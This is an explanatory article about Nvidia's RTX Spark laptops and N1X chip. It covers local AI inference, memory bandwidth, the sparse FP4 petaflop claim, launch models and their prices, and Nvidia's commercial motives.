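# Nvidia's RTX Spark laptops and the running of AI models on personal computers

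## What is RTX Spark, and what does it mean to run AI on your own PC?

RTX Spark is Nvidia's chip platform for slim Windows laptops and compact desktop computers. Six makers (ASUS, Dell, HP, Lenovo, Microsoft and MSI) began selling the first laptops on October 16, 2026 (Reed, *NVIDIA Ships Rtx Spark With 1 Petaflop for Windows PCs*, 2026). The chip, called N1X, combines an Arm processor and an Nvidia graphics processor, which share up to 128GB of memory. Nvidia aims it at video editing and other creative work, games, and above all AI models and agents that run on the PC itself.

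Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, unveiled the platform at the Computex trade fair in Taipei on June 1. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Officially Enters PC Market* (2026) described the chip as fundamentally similar to the GB10, which already powered DGX Spark, Nvidia's small Linux desktop for AI developers. At the IFA electronics fair in Berlin on September 3, Nvidia confirmed that the N1X would come in two configurations and ship in October, according to Windows Central's *NVIDIA confirms RTX Spark configurations and availability* (2026). Preorders opened on October 7, the day Microsoft showed its own RTX Spark machines in San Francisco, as Chiappetta and Killian reported in *Windows, Surface And RTX Spark Event* (2026). Compact desktops from ASUS, Dell and MSI followed the laptops on November 18.

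### What happens when a model runs on the PC

Most people have only used AI models that run on other computers, through a website or an app. Suppose a tenant wants a model on her own laptop to write a short summary of her twenty-page rental contract.

She first needs a model that she can download. A language model consists almost entirely of parameters, also called weights, which are billions of numbers that its developer sets by training it on enormous amounts of text. Some developers publish these numbers, and models that anyone can download and run are called open-weight models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the weights of their best models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier on common benchmarks, depending on the ability tested.

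When the tenant starts the model, a program copies the parameters from the laptop's disk into its memory. The program then splits the contract and her request into tokens, pieces of text that are often only part of a word. The model processes all of these tokens together, so this phase is quick. It then writes the summary one token at a time, adding each token to the text and using the longer text to predict the next one. *Towards Green AI* (2026) describes this loop. If the summary so far is "The tenant must", the next token might be "pay", and the model then predicts what follows "The tenant must pay".

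The two phases strain different parts of the machine. Reading a whole prompt at once involves a great deal of arithmetic on many tokens, so the speed of the arithmetic sets the pace. In writing there is only one new token to work on at a time, but the chip still has to fetch the model's parameters from memory for each one, so what counts is how fast it can fetch them. (Some models, known as mixtures of experts, use only part of their parameters for each token, and so have less to fetch.)

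*Benchmarking locally hosted language models for journal editorial work* (Ozaki, 2026) tested twenty open-weight models on a DGX Spark to see whether they could help a scientific journal check manuscripts. In one run, the machine read a prompt of 13,029 tokens, about the length of a twenty-page contract, in 16.9 seconds, or about 770 tokens a second. It then took 580.6 seconds to write 19,219 tokens, or about 33 a second. Nvidia tuned the laptop chip for lower power than the one in the DGX Spark, so these figures are a better guide to the gap between reading and writing speeds than to how fast an RTX Spark laptop is.

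At 33 tokens a second, a 500-token summary would take about 15 seconds, which is bearable. But many current models write out long reasoning before they answer, and the user has to wait for that too. In three of Ozaki's 62 model runs on the main checking task, the model used its whole allowance of 24,576 tokens on reasoning and never answered.

A cloud service runs the same steps in a data center. The tenant's laptop sends the contract over the internet to the company's servers, the model there reads it and writes the summary, and the laptop displays the text as it comes back. Because her laptop does hardly any of the work, a cheap one is enough, and the model can be far larger than anything a laptop could hold. But the company receives a copy of the contract. Developers who build on such a model usually pay by the token.

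An agent is an AI model that carries out a task in several steps, using programs, files or websites. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes agents as systems that pursue a goal, often one the user has put in ordinary language, with tools such as a memory, a web browser and control of a computer. If the tenant asks an agent whether her landlord may raise the rent, it might search her folders for the contract, read it, look up the local rules on the web and draft a letter. Each step requires more reading and writing, so an agent uses many more tokens than a chatbot that answers one question, which affects the cost and how long she waits.

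### Why an ordinary gaming laptop runs out of room

A gaming laptop has a fast graphics processor, often made by Nvidia, that is good at the arithmetic AI models need, but it doesn't have enough memory for large models. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140GB at the usual 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), and no ordinary laptop has that much memory of any kind.

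Quantization shrinks a model by storing each parameter in fewer bits, which rounds its value. Sixteen bits can distinguish 65,536 values and four bits only 16, so the rounding is severe. Common formats reduce the error by giving each small group of parameters its own scale. At four bits, the same model shrinks to 35GB. *LLM Inference at the Edge* (2026), which compares phones and other small devices as hosts for language models, reports a minimal decline in how well the model predicts text.

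But 35GB is still too much for a gaming laptop, because it has two separate memories. The processor, Windows and most programs use the main one. The graphics processor has its own, which it can read much faster but which is small. Even the laptop version of the RTX 5090, the top graphics card in the generation Nvidia launched in 2025, has 24GB. A large main memory helps less than its size suggests, because the graphics processor has to fetch parameters over and over to write an answer, and it can reach main memory only through a slower connection.

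Unified memory removes the division by having the processor and the graphics processor share one pool, so a model can use most of the computer's memory. Ozaki's DGX Spark, with 119 gibibytes of usable memory (about 128GB), could run models with 3.3GB to 81GB of parameters, a range Ozaki attributes to unified memory. Windows limits the graphics processor to part of the pool. Microsoft's *Introducing a powerful new chapter for Windows PCs* (2026) says that the company raised this limit for RTX Spark so that larger models would load.

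None of this helps much if the memory pool is small. The cheaper of the two N1X configurations arranges memory the same way as the 128GB machines, but Windows Central reported that it comes with only 24GB or 32GB, and Windows and every open program use some of that. The 35GB model would not fit there either.

A computer can also run a model that does not fit in its memory. *DeepInfer-Mac* (2026) describes running a mixture-of-experts model of about 750 billion parameters on an Apple laptop with 24GB of memory. The software keeps most of the model on disk and loads parts as they are needed. While the model writes, each token uses only a few of the "experts" in each layer, so the amount to load stays manageable. Reading a long prompt is more demanding, because its many tokens may together use most of the experts. The model runs, but slowly. When people say that a laptop "cannot run" a large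 model, they generally mean that it would run too slowly to be tolerable.

### What Nvidia and Microsoft promise

The companies are marketing these PCs as assistants that do work for their users, as well as machines that can hold a model's parameters. When it unveiled the chip, NVIDIA (2026) promised a computer that moves "from tool to teammate". Huang said that people had spent forty years launching apps, clicking and typing, and that now they would ask "and the PC does the work". Gibson reported in *OEMs roll out Nvidia RTC Spark laptops* (2026) that the "teammate" phrase was used again at the October launch, along with a promise that the PC would complete tasks, generate assets and write code.

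Huang also called RTX Spark the first completely reinvented line of PCs in 40 years, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts RTX Spark processor for Windows laptops, compact desktops* (2026). That is a stretch, since Apple has built Macs around unified memory since 2020 and Nvidia was already selling a machine with unified memory, the DGX Spark. A stronger case for the new machines is that they combine a large unified memory with Windows and CUDA, the Nvidia programming platform for which much AI software is written.

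People often cite privacy, the absence of per-token charges, and offline use as practical reasons to run AI locally. Each reason has some merit, but the benefit is often more limited than it sounds.

Privacy is probably the best of them. Walker (2026), in *NVIDIA RTX Spark Compact Desktops Out Now*, writes on Nvidia's behalf that running supported models locally keeps "locally processed code and files on the PC". For some users this decides the matter. Ozaki's journal editors handle unpublished manuscripts, and large publishers such as Elsevier and Springer Nature warn reviewers against uploading these to AI tools. Nobody outside an AI company can easily check what it does with the text it receives, either. Another example comes from Nvidia: Rastogi (2026), in *Thin, Light and Built for Everything*, presents a speech model that can transcribe a recorded meeting, label the speakers and list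 the decisions they made. Plenty of people would rather not send such a recording to a stranger's server. (The quantized versions meant for RTX Spark were still "coming soon" when Rastogi wrote, on October 28.)

The word "locally" matters in Walker's sentence because an agent that searches the web for the tenant's rent rules sends out a query that may reveal a lot about her. Nvidia clearly expects some traffic of this kind, since one of the tools it announced in June can disguise personal information in requests to cloud models.

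Walker says that local models avoid the per-token charges of cloud services, and in June Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, spoke of "unmetered intelligence" for every home and every desk. The savings could add up for an agent that works all day, but the user has to buy the laptop first and pay for the electricity it uses. RTX Spark laptops started at $2,599 when preorders opened, according to Roach's *Pre-orders are live on Nvidia RTX Spark devices* (2026). The number of tokens needed to recover that cost depends on which cloud model the laptop replaces, and on whether the local model does the job well enough to replace it.

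A local model can run offline once its parameters are on the laptop's disk, so you could use it to summarize a contract on a plane with the Wi-Fi off. Microsoft similarly says that agents on these PCs can reason over long texts "without round-tripping to the cloud". An agent still needs a connection if its task involves a website or an email account.

Nvidia also argues that programs such as OpenClaw and Hermes Agent are very popular with developers, but that other people have held back because they could not run agents securely and privately on their main PC. Bengio and colleagues give this some independent support, naming security as a barrier to the adoption of agents, along with reliability and trustworthiness. Moving the model onto the laptop helps with privacy, but it does not make agents more reliable. An agent that misreads an instruction and deletes the wrong folder does the same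 damage wherever its model is stored, and on the owner's main PC the folder is more likely to be one she needs.

Despite the slogans, it is not entirely clear how much of the work is supposed to stay on the PC. In June Huang listed "frontier models" among the things that RTX Spark would put on a laptop. By October Yusuf Mehdi, an executive vice-president at Microsoft, was describing "hybrid intelligence", in which AI runs locally when that makes sense and uses the cloud when needed. Nvidia's Switchyard program now sorts tasks inside Hermes Agent. It sends everyday tasks to the model on the PC and can send those that need advanced reasoning to a cloud model. For tasks sent to the cloud, the user again pays per token, needs a connection, and has some text sent to a company's servers.

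## What is inside the chip, and what does "1 petaflop" measure?

The N1X consists of two pieces of silicon, or chiplets, in one package. One holds the Arm processor, which Nvidia designed with the Taiwanese company MediaTek. The other holds a graphics processor from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which also includes its RTX 50 graphics cards. Together they have 70 billion transistors, according to StorageReview (2026), and TSMC makes them on its 3-nanometer process.

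Nvidia publishes core counts, memory sizes and power for RTX Spark, but its specification table leaves out cache sizes and memory bandwidth. Those figures have to come from press reports or from tests of the GB10 chip in the DGX Spark. The GB10 is a good stand-in for most purposes. Timm, in *RTX Spark (N1X) im Test*, traces the N1X's architecture directly to it, and Wccftech treats the two as the same chip under different product names. The main differences are in power and perhaps memory speed.

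### The parts

Nvidia calls the processor "Grace", a name it also uses for its data-center processors, though the resemblance is loose. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia DGX Spark review* notes that the GB10 uses off-the-shelf Arm Cortex cores, while Nvidia's servers use Arm's Neoverse cores. HotHardware lists the same Cortex cores for RTX Spark: ten fast ones (Cortex-X925) and ten power-saving ones (Cortex-A725), with a top speed of 4.1GHz.

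Each core has a cache, a small and very fast memory for data it has used recently. In the GB10, each fast core has 2MB and each power-saving core has 512KB. The cores form two clusters of ten, and the cores in each cluster share another cache. Tom's Hardware lists these shared caches as 16MB and 8MB, while Wccftech lists both as 16MB. Tom's Hardware is more likely right, since Chips and Cheese's *Inside Nvidia GB10’s Memory Subsystem, from the CPU Side* also found that the clusters differ in cache capacity. A separate 16MB cache smooths out memory traffic across the whole chip.

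The full graphics processor has 6,144 CUDA cores, Nvidia's term for its basic arithmetic units, and its own 24MB cache (again a GB10 figure). The important parts for AI are its tensor cores, which multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, because that is most of what a language model does. The caches are of limited help, because a model with gigabytes of parameters is far too large for 24MB.

Microsoft's product page for its own RTX Spark laptop, *Surface Laptop Ultra*, also mentions an NPU, a separate processor for AI tasks. The NPU qualifies the laptop for the AI features that Microsoft reserves for Copilot+ PCs. The petaflop claim applies only to the graphics processor.

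Nvidia's NVLink-C2C connection joins the two chiplets. TechInsights' *NVIDIA GB10 Superchip (from DGX Spark) Advanced Packaging (Chiplet) Analysis* (2025) places the GB10's memory system on the processor's side, so every parameter the graphics processor fetches must cross this link. The link carries up to 600GB a second. Android Authority describes that figure as bidirectional, which would mean about 300GB a second each way, roughly what the memory can deliver.

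In *Spark CPU*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, one user quoted a headline that gave the 600 figure as RTX Spark's memory bandwidth, and said that if this was true, DGX Spark owners "got burned big time". Other users corrected him, saying the memory itself was supposed to manage about 300GB a second.

That lower number also appears in the press. Tom's Hardware, writing about the Surface Laptop Ultra, gives "up to 300 GB/s", and Tom's Guide's *Microsoft’s Surface Laptop Ultra packs an Nvidia Spark chip* gives the same figure. For the DGX Spark, NVIDIA specifies 273GB/s. The difference is probably due to memory speed. Both chips use LPDDR5X, a low-power type of memory common in phones and thin laptops, and both have a 256-bit connection, which moves 32 bytes at a time. The DGX Spark's memory makes 8,533 million transfers a second, which works out to 273GB/s. Wccftech reports that the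 GB10 supports memory of up to 9,400 million transfers a second, which would give 301GB/s. So 300GB/s is plausible for RTX Spark, but it would depend on the laptop maker fitting the faster memory, and Nvidia has not put the number in its table.

In practice, programs get less bandwidth than either figure. Owners of four GB10 machines posted measurements of between 200 and 213GB/s on Nvidia's forum. If an RTX Spark laptop rated at 300GB/s loses the same share, its graphics processor will get about 220 to 234GB/s.

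### Which versions are on sale

NVIDIA lists two versions of the N1X for laptops and one for compact desktops. The desktop version has the same cores as the larger laptop version but a higher power limit, so one could count either two variants, as Timm does, or three.

| | Processor cores | Graphics cores | Maximum memory | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N1X, larger laptop version | 20 | 6,144 | 128GB | 45–80 W |
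| N1X, smaller laptop version | 18 | 5,120 | 64GB | 45–80 W |
| N1X, compact desktops | 20 | 6,144 | 128GB | 140 W |
| GB10 in DGX Spark | 20 | 6,144 | 128GB | 140 W |

The 64GB limit in the second row is new. In September the smaller version still stopped at 32GB, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's RTX Spark N1X launches in October for laptops and desktops*, although in August Notebookcheck had reported a benchmark entry for an 18-core engineering sample with 64GB. The higher limit matters for AI because the 35GB model from the earlier example fits in 64GB but not in 32GB.

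Laptop makers choose how much memory to install. Microsoft sells the Surface Laptop Ultra with 24, 32, 48, 64 or 128GB, and says its processor has "up to" 20 cores, which implies that some models use the smaller chip.

The same August benchmark entry lists the 18-core version with one cluster of ten cores and one of eight. HotHardware had heard in June that it would have nine fast cores and nine power-saving ones. Both can be true if Nvidia switches off one core of each kind in the same cluster. Chipmakers often switch off cores so they can sell chips in which a few are faulty.

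HotHardware also reported rumors of a cheaper chip called the N1, with 10 or 12 processor cores and at most 2,560 graphics cores. Its memory connection would be half as wide, giving it about half the bandwidth. The N1 does not appear in Nvidia's table.

The power figures measure the heat that the cooling system must remove from the processor and graphics processor together during long, heavy use. The highest figure for an RTX Spark laptop is 80 watts, little more than half of what the GB10 gets in a DGX Spark. HotHardware expects the laptops to go well above 80 watts in short bursts.

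### What the petaflop counts

A petaflop is a thousand trillion arithmetic operations a second, or 1,000 teraflops. Nvidia promises "up to" one, in FP4.

FP4 is a very coarse number format. Each number has four bits and can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with a plus or minus sign. Nvidia's variant, NVFP4, reduces the rounding error by giving every block of 16 numbers its own scale. Circuits for such short numbers are small and fast, which is why chipmakers like to quote speeds in FP4. The chip's peak speed is lower at higher precision.

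The 1-petaflop figure also depends on sparsity, a method of skipping multiplications by zero. Nvidia's tensor cores can do this only if at least two parameters in each group of four consecutive ones are zero. The chip then skips half of the multiplications, but the figure still includes them.

Nvidia acknowledges this, though not prominently. Microsoft's *Introducing Surface Laptop Ultra* (2026) advertises "1 petaflop of AI compute" with a footnote, credited to Nvidia, that reads "Based on 1 Theoretical FP4 TOPS using the sparsity feature." (The "1" must be a slip, since TOPS are trillions of operations a second and a petaflop is 1,000 of them.) Microsoft's product page now has the note without the stray number, and Nvidia's specifications for the DGX Spark carry the same qualification. *1PFLOP*, a reply to a forum user who asked how the DGX Spark could reach a petaflop, also describes the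 figure as a peak for NVFP4 with sparsity enabled.

Tom's Hardware calls the petaflop figure "mostly marketing". Without sparsity, the figure falls to about 500 teraflops, which is the more useful number for most people because few of the models they download have the necessary pattern of zeros. Developers have to force that pattern onto a model, usually reducing its quality.

Tests support the figure, however. After seeing many people question the claim, a developer wrote a small program to test it and published the results for a GB10 as *GB10 really does hit ~1 PFLOP NVFP4 (2:4 sparse)*. His machine reached 511 teraflops without sparsity and between 1,014 and 1,022 with it. Owners of GB10 computers from Asus, HP, Lenovo and Nvidia then ran the program and got between 973 and 1,008 with sparsity.

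The test runs the chip under the most favorable conditions, because it repeatedly multiplies numbers already inside the graphics processor and never uses the main memory. When the developer ran a full multiplication of large tables of numbers with Nvidia's software for the task, the best result without sparsity was about 375 teraflops. The version he wrote by hand reached 112 teraflops.

All of these machines were GB10 desktops with a 140-watt limit, and whether an RTX Spark laptop can match them depends mostly on how fast its graphics processor runs. The developer's chip ran at about 2.6GHz during the test. One Asus owner, who had deliberately slowed his to 1.99GHz, got 390 teraflops without sparsity and 780 with it. These results imply that 6,144 cores need about 2.5GHz to reach a petaflop. The compact desktops should manage that, since they have the same cores and power limit as the DGX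 Spark. The larger laptop version may do so for a while, but holding 2.5GHz within 80 watts is much harder, especially when the CPU is also busy.

The smaller version probably cannot reach 1 petaflop. With 5,120 cores, it would need to run at about 3.05GHz, slightly above the GB10 graphics processor's maximum of 3.0GHz. At 2.6GHz it would reach about 850 teraflops with sparsity and 425 without. Nvidia's "up to" allows for this, but the 1-petaflop figure applies to the bigger chip, not the one in cheaper RTX Spark laptops.

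### Why a petaflop speeds up reading more than writing

Writing an answer takes little arithmetic. For each new token, the 70-billion-parameter model needs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 140 billion operations, which take 0.28 milliseconds at 500 teraflops. But the chip must also fetch all 35GB of the model from memory, which takes 128 milliseconds at 273GB/s, so the tensor cores are idle more than 99% of the time.

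Even if sparsity worked perfectly and doubled the speed of the arithmetic, the calculation would take 0.14 milliseconds instead of 0.28, and the user would notice no difference because fetching data from memory would take as long as before. Faster memory would shorten the wait almost in proportion.

Reading a prompt is different because the chip can fetch a parameter once and use it for many tokens. With about 450 tokens in a batch, the arithmetic takes as long as the fetching, and with more tokens it takes longer. The tenant's contract had about 13,000 tokens. Even at the full 500 teraflops, the multiplications for all of them would take 3.6 seconds, while fetching the parameters once would take an eighth of a second. Software usually splits a long prompt into batches and so fetches the parameters several times, but the arithmetic still takes longer than the fetching if the batches are large.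 A chip with half the arithmetic speed would therefore take about twice as long to start answering.

The FP4 format helps with writing because four-bit parameters take up half as much space as eight-bit ones, so the chip has half as much to fetch. This is unrelated to the petaflop, and any other four-bit format brings much the same benefit, even on a chip that cannot calculate in FP4.

Some programs also use the idle tensor cores while the model generates text. They guess the next few tokens, which takes little computation, and the model then checks all the guesses in a single pass through its parameters. Each correct guess saves a pass. The gain depends on how often the guesses are right, so it tends to be larger for predictable text such as computer code.

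The chip can also run image and video generators. These do much more arithmetic than language models for each byte they fetch, so the tensor cores matter more for them.

### The same cores on a graphics card

The desktop RTX 5070, a mid-range graphics card, has 6,144 Blackwell cores, the same number as the N1X. Nvidia rates it at 988 trillion AI operations a second, or nearly 1 petaflop, apparently counted in the same generous way as the N1X's figure.

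The RTX 5070 has only 12GB of memory, but it is a much faster type, GDDR7, which delivers 672GB/s according to Tom's Hardware. The card also has twice as much cache as the GB10's graphics processor, 48MB against 24MB, though the GB10's additional 16MB cache may make up for some of the difference. The N1X's processor and graphics processor share 273 to 300GB/s of bandwidth, while the RTX 5070 doesn't share its bandwidth with a processor.

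Even cheap gaming laptops have faster graphics memory than the N1X. For laptops, NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX* lists 384GB/s for the RTX 5050, the smallest card of the generation, and 896GB/s for the RTX 5090. With its faster memory, a desktop RTX 5070 should generate text more than twice as fast as an RTX Spark laptop when the model is small enough to fit on the card. But the laptop RTX 5050 has 8GB of memory and the laptop RTX 5090 has 24GB, and the 35GB model would not fit on any of these three cards.

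## Which laptops went on sale, what do they cost, and what is Nvidia's stake?

The cheapest RTX Spark laptops cost $2,599.99 in the US. Microsoft charges $5,899.99 for its 128GB version, and memory accounts for about three-quarters of the difference.

### The launch models

In June, Manila Bulletin (2026) listed six launch laptops, one from each maker, including HP's OmniBook X 14. HP confirmed that month that it was planning two models, according to Tom's Guide's *All 8 laptops launching with Nvidia RTX Spark this fall*. The other model, the OmniBook Ultra 16, evidently came first. HP offered it in October, and *HP Omnibook Ultra 16 Review* (Killian, 2026) calls it HP's first machine with the N1X.

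ASUS also makes a smaller ProArt P14, and *RTX Spark Laptops*, a page from the Malaysian retailer EMARQUE, lists a Lenovo Yoga 9n 2-in-1 as well as the Yoga Pro 9n.

| Laptop | Screen | Other details | Lowest US price |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASUS ProArt P14 | 14-inch OLED | 90Wh battery | $2,599.99 |
| ASUS ProArt P16 | 16-inch, up to 1,600 nits | 99.9Wh battery | – |
| Dell XPS 16 Creator Edition | 16-inch tandem OLED | HDMI port, SD card reader | $3,799 |
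| HP OmniBook Ultra 16 | 16-inch OLED | Aluminum body, at least 32GB of memory | $3,199 |
| Lenovo Yoga Pro 9n | Tandem OLED on the June list | Ordered in by the Malaysian retailer | – |
| Microsoft Surface Laptop Ultra | 15-inch mini-LED, up to 2,000 nits | Under 18mm and 4.5 pounds, 24GB to 128GB of memory | $2,599.99 |
| MSI Prestige N16 Flip AI+ | 16-inch OLED, 3,840 by 2,160 pixels | Converts into a tablet | – |

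The ASUS battery sizes and Dell's ports come from the makers' June announcements, which Stuff (2026) summarized. The P16's battery is 99.9 watt-hours because airlines generally let passengers carry batteries of up to 100 watt-hours without asking permission.

The Surface has a mini-LED screen, a liquid-crystal display with many small lights behind it. Manila Bulletin wrongly described the whole range as having tandem OLED screens, which stack two light-emitting layers for extra brightness. Microsoft advertises a peak of 2,000 nits for the Surface, but a footnote limits this to HDR content and a tenth of the screen. The screen supports touch but not a pen, which is odd for a laptop meant partly for artists.

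According to the same June list, the laptops would be "as slim as 14mm" and as light as 3 pounds, but those are the lowest figures for the range. The Surface is close to 18mm thick and weighs nearly 4.5 pounds, according to Gizchina's *Microsoft Surface Laptop Ultra Is Here With 128GB RAM and RTX Spark* (2026).

A report of Nvidia's launch post gave a starting price of $2,399, but US buyers could not preorder a laptop at that price. GamesRadar+'s *The cheapest Nvidia RTX Spark gaming laptops are $2,599.99*, which surveyed all six makers' models on October 9, found the Surface and the ProArt P14 tied for cheapest at $2,599.99. Roach and Microsoft's store give the same starting price. Both laptops had the smaller, 18-core version of the chip.

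*Planning to buy an RTX Spark laptop?* (Hunt, 2026) puts the Dell's starting price at $3,799 and describes a range from the Surface up to the Dell, so the ProArt P16 and the MSI probably start between the two. These prices are for the cheapest version of each laptop, and those versions differ. For instance, the $3,199 HP has 32GB of memory, while the $2,599.99 Surface has 24GB.

The HP configuration Killian tested cost $6,229. He praised how well it ran AI models but thought the price might be hard to justify for anything else.

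### What each step in memory costs

The Surface Laptop Ultra is the best laptop for estimating the price of memory because enough of its prices are known to separate memory from the chip and storage. Gizchina lists versions with 24GB and 32GB of memory. Windows Central's *I looked at every Surface Laptop Ultra configuration* identifies the chips in the cheapest and most expensive versions, and gives the lowest price for a version with the 20-core chip.

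| Surface Laptop Ultra | Price | Added cost | What the added cost buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 cores, 24GB memory, 512GB storage | $2,599.99 | – | – |
| 18 cores, 24GB memory, 1TB storage | $2,999.99 | $400 | Storage |
| 18 cores, 32GB memory, 1TB storage | $3,299.99 | $300 | 8GB of memory and Windows 11 Pro |
| 20 cores, 32GB memory, 1TB storage | $3,699.99 | $400 | Larger chip |
| 20 cores, 128GB memory, 1TB storage | $5,899.99 | $2,200 | 96GB of memory |

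(Gizchina gives no core count for the second and third versions. They must have 18 cores, since the cheapest 20-core Surface costs $3,699.99.)

The last step costs about $23 per gigabyte. The step from 24GB to 32GB costs $37.50 per gigabyte, but that includes an upgrade from Windows 11 Home to Pro, which Microsoft has long sold separately for $99. Without the upgrade, the memory costs about $25 per gigabyte, so Microsoft seems to charge a fairly steady rate.

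The Surface also comes with 48GB or 64GB of memory. At $23 per gigabyte, these versions would cost about $4,070 and $4,430 with the larger chip and 1TB of storage, though Microsoft may have set the prices differently.

A buyer can therefore spend $3,699.99 on a Surface with the full-size chip and still not have enough memory for the 35GB model from the earlier example. Windows Central recommends this version as the starting point for most advanced users. The bigger chip adds graphics cores and no memory, so the advice may be sound for video or 3D work, but the chip is a poor use of $400 for running large language models.

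Microsoft also advertises support for models of up to 120 billion parameters. At four bits each, the parameters take up 60GB. A 64GB laptop would have 4GB left for Windows, open programs and the text the model is working on. That is not realistic, so in practice a model of that size requires the $5,899.99 version.

Microsoft says owners can upgrade the Surface's storage, but laptop makers normally solder this type of memory to the circuit board. Someone who buys 32GB and later wants to run a larger AI model will probably need another laptop.

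From October 7 to November 23, Microsoft's "Break up with your MacBook" promotion offered up to $1,000 to customers in the US and Canada who bought a Surface Laptop Ultra and traded in an old device. The amount depended on both the new laptop and the old device.

### The memory shortage

GamesRadar+ blames the high prices on the amount of memory in these laptops, because shortages have made memory expensive. It notes that $2,599.99 is about the usual price of a gaming laptop with an RTX 5070 Ti, a faster graphics card than the RTX 5070 that Nvidia compared its new chip to.

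AI is a major cause of the shortage. AI servers need a lot of memory, and the same few companies (mainly Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron) supply both data centers and laptop makers. When these companies use more of their factory capacity for server memory, less is left for PCs and the price of PC memory rises.

Microsoft had already raised the prices of its other computers before RTX Spark arrived. Yanko Design's *Microsoft Just Raised Surface Prices $500* reported in June that the new Surface Pro started at $1,499 and the new Surface Laptop at $1,599. Those prices were $500 and $600 above the 2024 models, largely because demand for AI hardware had raised component costs. Later that month, Microsoft added versions of two smaller Surface models with only 8GB of memory, starting at $849 (Bowden, 2026, *Microsoft quietly launches 8GB RAM models of the Surface Pro*).

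Local AI is awkward to sell in such a market because it mainly needs a lot of memory, which the boom in cloud AI has made expensive. Nvidia benefits from that boom more than almost any other company, but its data-center sales also help raise the price of the laptops that use its PC chip.

Analysts at the bank Morgan Stanley had forecast prices of at least $2,899 for a laptop with the N1X and $1,799 for one with the cheaper N1, according to Notebookcheck's *Nvidia RTX Spark laptop prices tipped*. The actual starting price was $300 below the N1X forecast, but that was for a laptop with the smaller version of the N1X and only 24GB of memory. The launch range included no N1 laptops, so nothing in it was priced near $1,799.

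### Outside the United States

The Surface starts at £2,599 in Britain, according to Microsoft, and $2,599 in America. The British price includes 20% value-added tax, without which it would be about £2,166, but American prices leave out sales tax. British buyers also have to buy the charger separately, while the American version comes with a 140-watt one.

In India, RTX Spark laptops started at Rs 299,399 in November.

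Availability varies by maker as well as by country. After the October launch, EMARQUE had the Surface, both ASUS laptops and the MSI in stock in Malaysia and promised to ship them within three working days. It ordered the two Lenovo models from the manufacturer after a customer paid. HP had not yet set Malaysian prices.

The choice should widen, since NVIDIA said in June that Acer and Gigabyte would bring out RTX Spark models after the first six makers.

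### Why Nvidia wants to be in the PC

Nvidia does not need the money from laptop sales. On November 17, 2026, it reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, about 93% of it from data centers, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). The remaining $8 billion or so came from everything else, including graphics cards for games and chips for cars.

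If Nvidia received $1,000 for each RTX Spark laptop, selling a million of them in a quarter would bring in $1 billion, less than 1% of the company's revenue. The $1,000 figure is invented, and probably generous for a machine that can cost $2,599.99 in a shop. Ars Technica's *Nvidia RTX Spark comes to Windows PCs* (2026) said in June that Nvidia's consumer devices now feel "more of a side project".

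CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, better explains the company's stake in the laptops. Programs written for CUDA do not usually run on other companies' chips unless someone adapts them. As more developers use it, more software works best on Nvidia hardware, and it becomes harder for data centers to switch to a competitor. A programmer can test a model on an RTX Spark laptop and then run much the same code on rented Nvidia servers. The laptops may bring in little money by themselves, but they help keep programmers on CUDA, which helps Nvidia sell server hardware.

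Macs threaten this arrangement. For years Apple has sold laptops with large unified memories, which made them popular for running language models at home. A developer who works on a Mac uses Apple's tools instead of CUDA, and Nvidia had no comparable Windows laptop to offer before RTX Spark. Wilson points out in *Top‑spec Surface Laptop Ultra goes out of stock during pre‑orders* that existing CUDA programs can run on RTX Spark without a translation layer.

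Nvidia is also trying to attract software companies whose customers aren't programmers. In June it announced that Adobe was rebuilding Photoshop and Premiere for RTX Spark, aiming to double the speed of their AI and graphics features. If Adobe's programs run best on Nvidia's chips, photographers and video editors will also have a reason to buy those chips.

The chip also lets Nvidia supply more of each laptop. In an ordinary gaming laptop, Nvidia supplies the graphics processor while Intel or AMD supplies the main processor. In an RTX Spark laptop, both come from Nvidia and its partner MediaTek. Intel or AMD therefore loses a sale, and Qualcomm, until now the main supplier of Arm chips for Windows PCs, faces a much richer competitor.

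Local AI does not yet seem a serious danger to Nvidia, although it could reduce demand for cloud AI, where the company makes most of its money. The hybrid systems that Nvidia and Microsoft promote still send difficult tasks to the cloud, where many of the servers use Nvidia chips. If more of the work does move to personal computers, Nvidia would prefer PCs with its own chip to Macs.

Nvidia has tried to enter the Windows PC market before. Microsoft's first Surface tablet, the Surface RT of 2012, used an Nvidia Arm chip and could not run programs made for Intel processors. It sold badly, and in 2013 Microsoft took a $900 million charge for the unsold stock. The new laptops can run most of those programs through translation, but they start at more than five times the Surface RT's $499 launch price.

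### Early demand

Within days of the start of preorders, the $5,899.99 Surface became the only version to go out of stock on Microsoft's US store. This first sign of demand would fit the idea that people want these laptops mainly for large AI models, for which the 128GB version is the obvious choice.

The empty listing could equally reflect a small supply. Wilson cites Wccftech's suggestion that Microsoft may have had few laptops to sell, and expensive memory would be a good reason to build only a few. Microsoft had released neither production nor sales figures when he wrote, so the empty listing could have meant a few hundred sales or many thousands. Wilson rightly declined to treat it as evidence of wider demand.

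## Which AI models fit in the memory, and how fast could they run?

A buyer can use two short calculations to estimate which models will fit in an RTX Spark laptop's memory and their maximum speed. The buyer can also use them to see why a model with 120 billion parameters can generate text many times faster than one with 70 billion.

### How much memory a model needs

The parameters usually take up most of the space:

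Memory for parameters (GB) = parameters (billions) × bits per parameter ÷ 8

At four bits per parameter, a 30-billion-parameter model takes 15GB. Downloaded files are usually somewhat larger. Nvidia's NVFP4 format adds an eight-bit scale for every 16 parameters, which brings the total to 4.5 bits per parameter, and developers often keep the most sensitive parts of a model at higher precision. In *Understanding Unified Memory on DGX Spark Running NemoClaw and Nemotron*, Denneman (2026) ran a version of Nvidia's 30-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Nano that was a 24GB download, or about 6.4 bits per parameter. When the file size is known, it is a better guide than an estimate based on the parameter count.

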